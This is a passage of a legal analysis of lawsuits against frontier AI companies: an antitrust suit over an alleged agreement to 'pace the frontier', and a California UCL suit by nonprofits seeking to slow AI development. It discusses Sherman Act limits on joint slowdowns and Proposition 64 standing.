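The nonprofits are suing to freeze frontier AI development, while the subscribers' antitrust suit challenges a deal to "pace the frontier." According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the subscribers are AI users in Florida and California, and the defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. The nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta.

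The main federal law on such deals is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't require a company to develop anything quickly. If Google stopped training new models, the subscribers would have no claim under section 1 unless Google had agreed with a competitor to stop. The UCL claim is about what each company builds, whether or not it has agreed to anything. So a developer can in principle comply with both laws by slowing down on its own.

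The developers say it is hard to slow down alone because each expects the others to overtake it. They could agree to slow down together, but a good motive wouldn't necessarily make that agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down because competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Under the UCL's balancing test, however, a judge could give great weight to danger to the public.

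The companies can cooperate in some ways. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors have been free to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. If the chief executives agreed in September only that the government should slow everyone down, they have a strong defense, but a promise to each other to slow down would be much riskier. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that frontier developers have more freedom to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For example, sharing the details of a failed test is very different from agreeing not to release a better model.

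An injunction could give developers who want to slow down a joint slowdown that they can't safely arrange among themselves. This may be the best practical argument for suing five companies together. The companies will probably still fight the suit, since a chief executive can favor a slowdown without wanting a San Francisco judge to set the terms.

### What the choice costs

By choosing the UCL, the nonprofits gave up any chance of damages, so winning wouldn't compensate them for the work they say they had to set aside. The companies wouldn't have to pay for harm they have already caused either, so the nonprofits lack the threat of a large award, which often persuades a defendant to settle. If their nuisance theory fails, the nonprofits will also have to rely on the word "unfair", whose meaning the California Supreme Court has left unsettled.

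Another drawback is that the companies can accuse the plaintiffs of bringing the kind of suit that Proposition 64 was supposed to end. The measure's opening section states that only the attorney general and local public officials should sue "on behalf of the general public." Opponents had warned that it would weaken private enforcement of environmental and public health laws, and about 59 percent of voters approved it anyway. This weakens the usual reply, which is that voters were angry about lawyers who squeezed settlements out of small businesses, and Google is not a small business.

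Proposition 64 soon affected a serious advocacy group, Californians for Disability Rights, which had sued the department store chain Mervyn's because its aisles were too narrow for wheelchairs. The group didn't claim to have lost anything itself, and in 2006 the California Supreme Court held that the new standing rule applied even though the group had sued before the measure passed. The companies can fairly say that Proposition 64 was never limited to shakedown suits.

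The nonprofits' better reply is that they satisfy the rule voters wrote. In the Mervyn's case, the court also said that Proposition 64 left the rules on business conduct unchanged and limited only who could sue to enforce them. Voters required plaintiffs to have lost money or property, though they could have banned suits by advocacy groups. Under *Aetna* and *McGill*, diverted staff time can count as such a loss, and a plaintiff may seek an injunction that mainly benefits the public.

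The companies can also point out that California's attorney general, whom voters trusted with such cases, sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits filed. That weakens the argument that nobody else will protect the public from OpenAI, but not the same argument about Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, which aren't defendants in that case.
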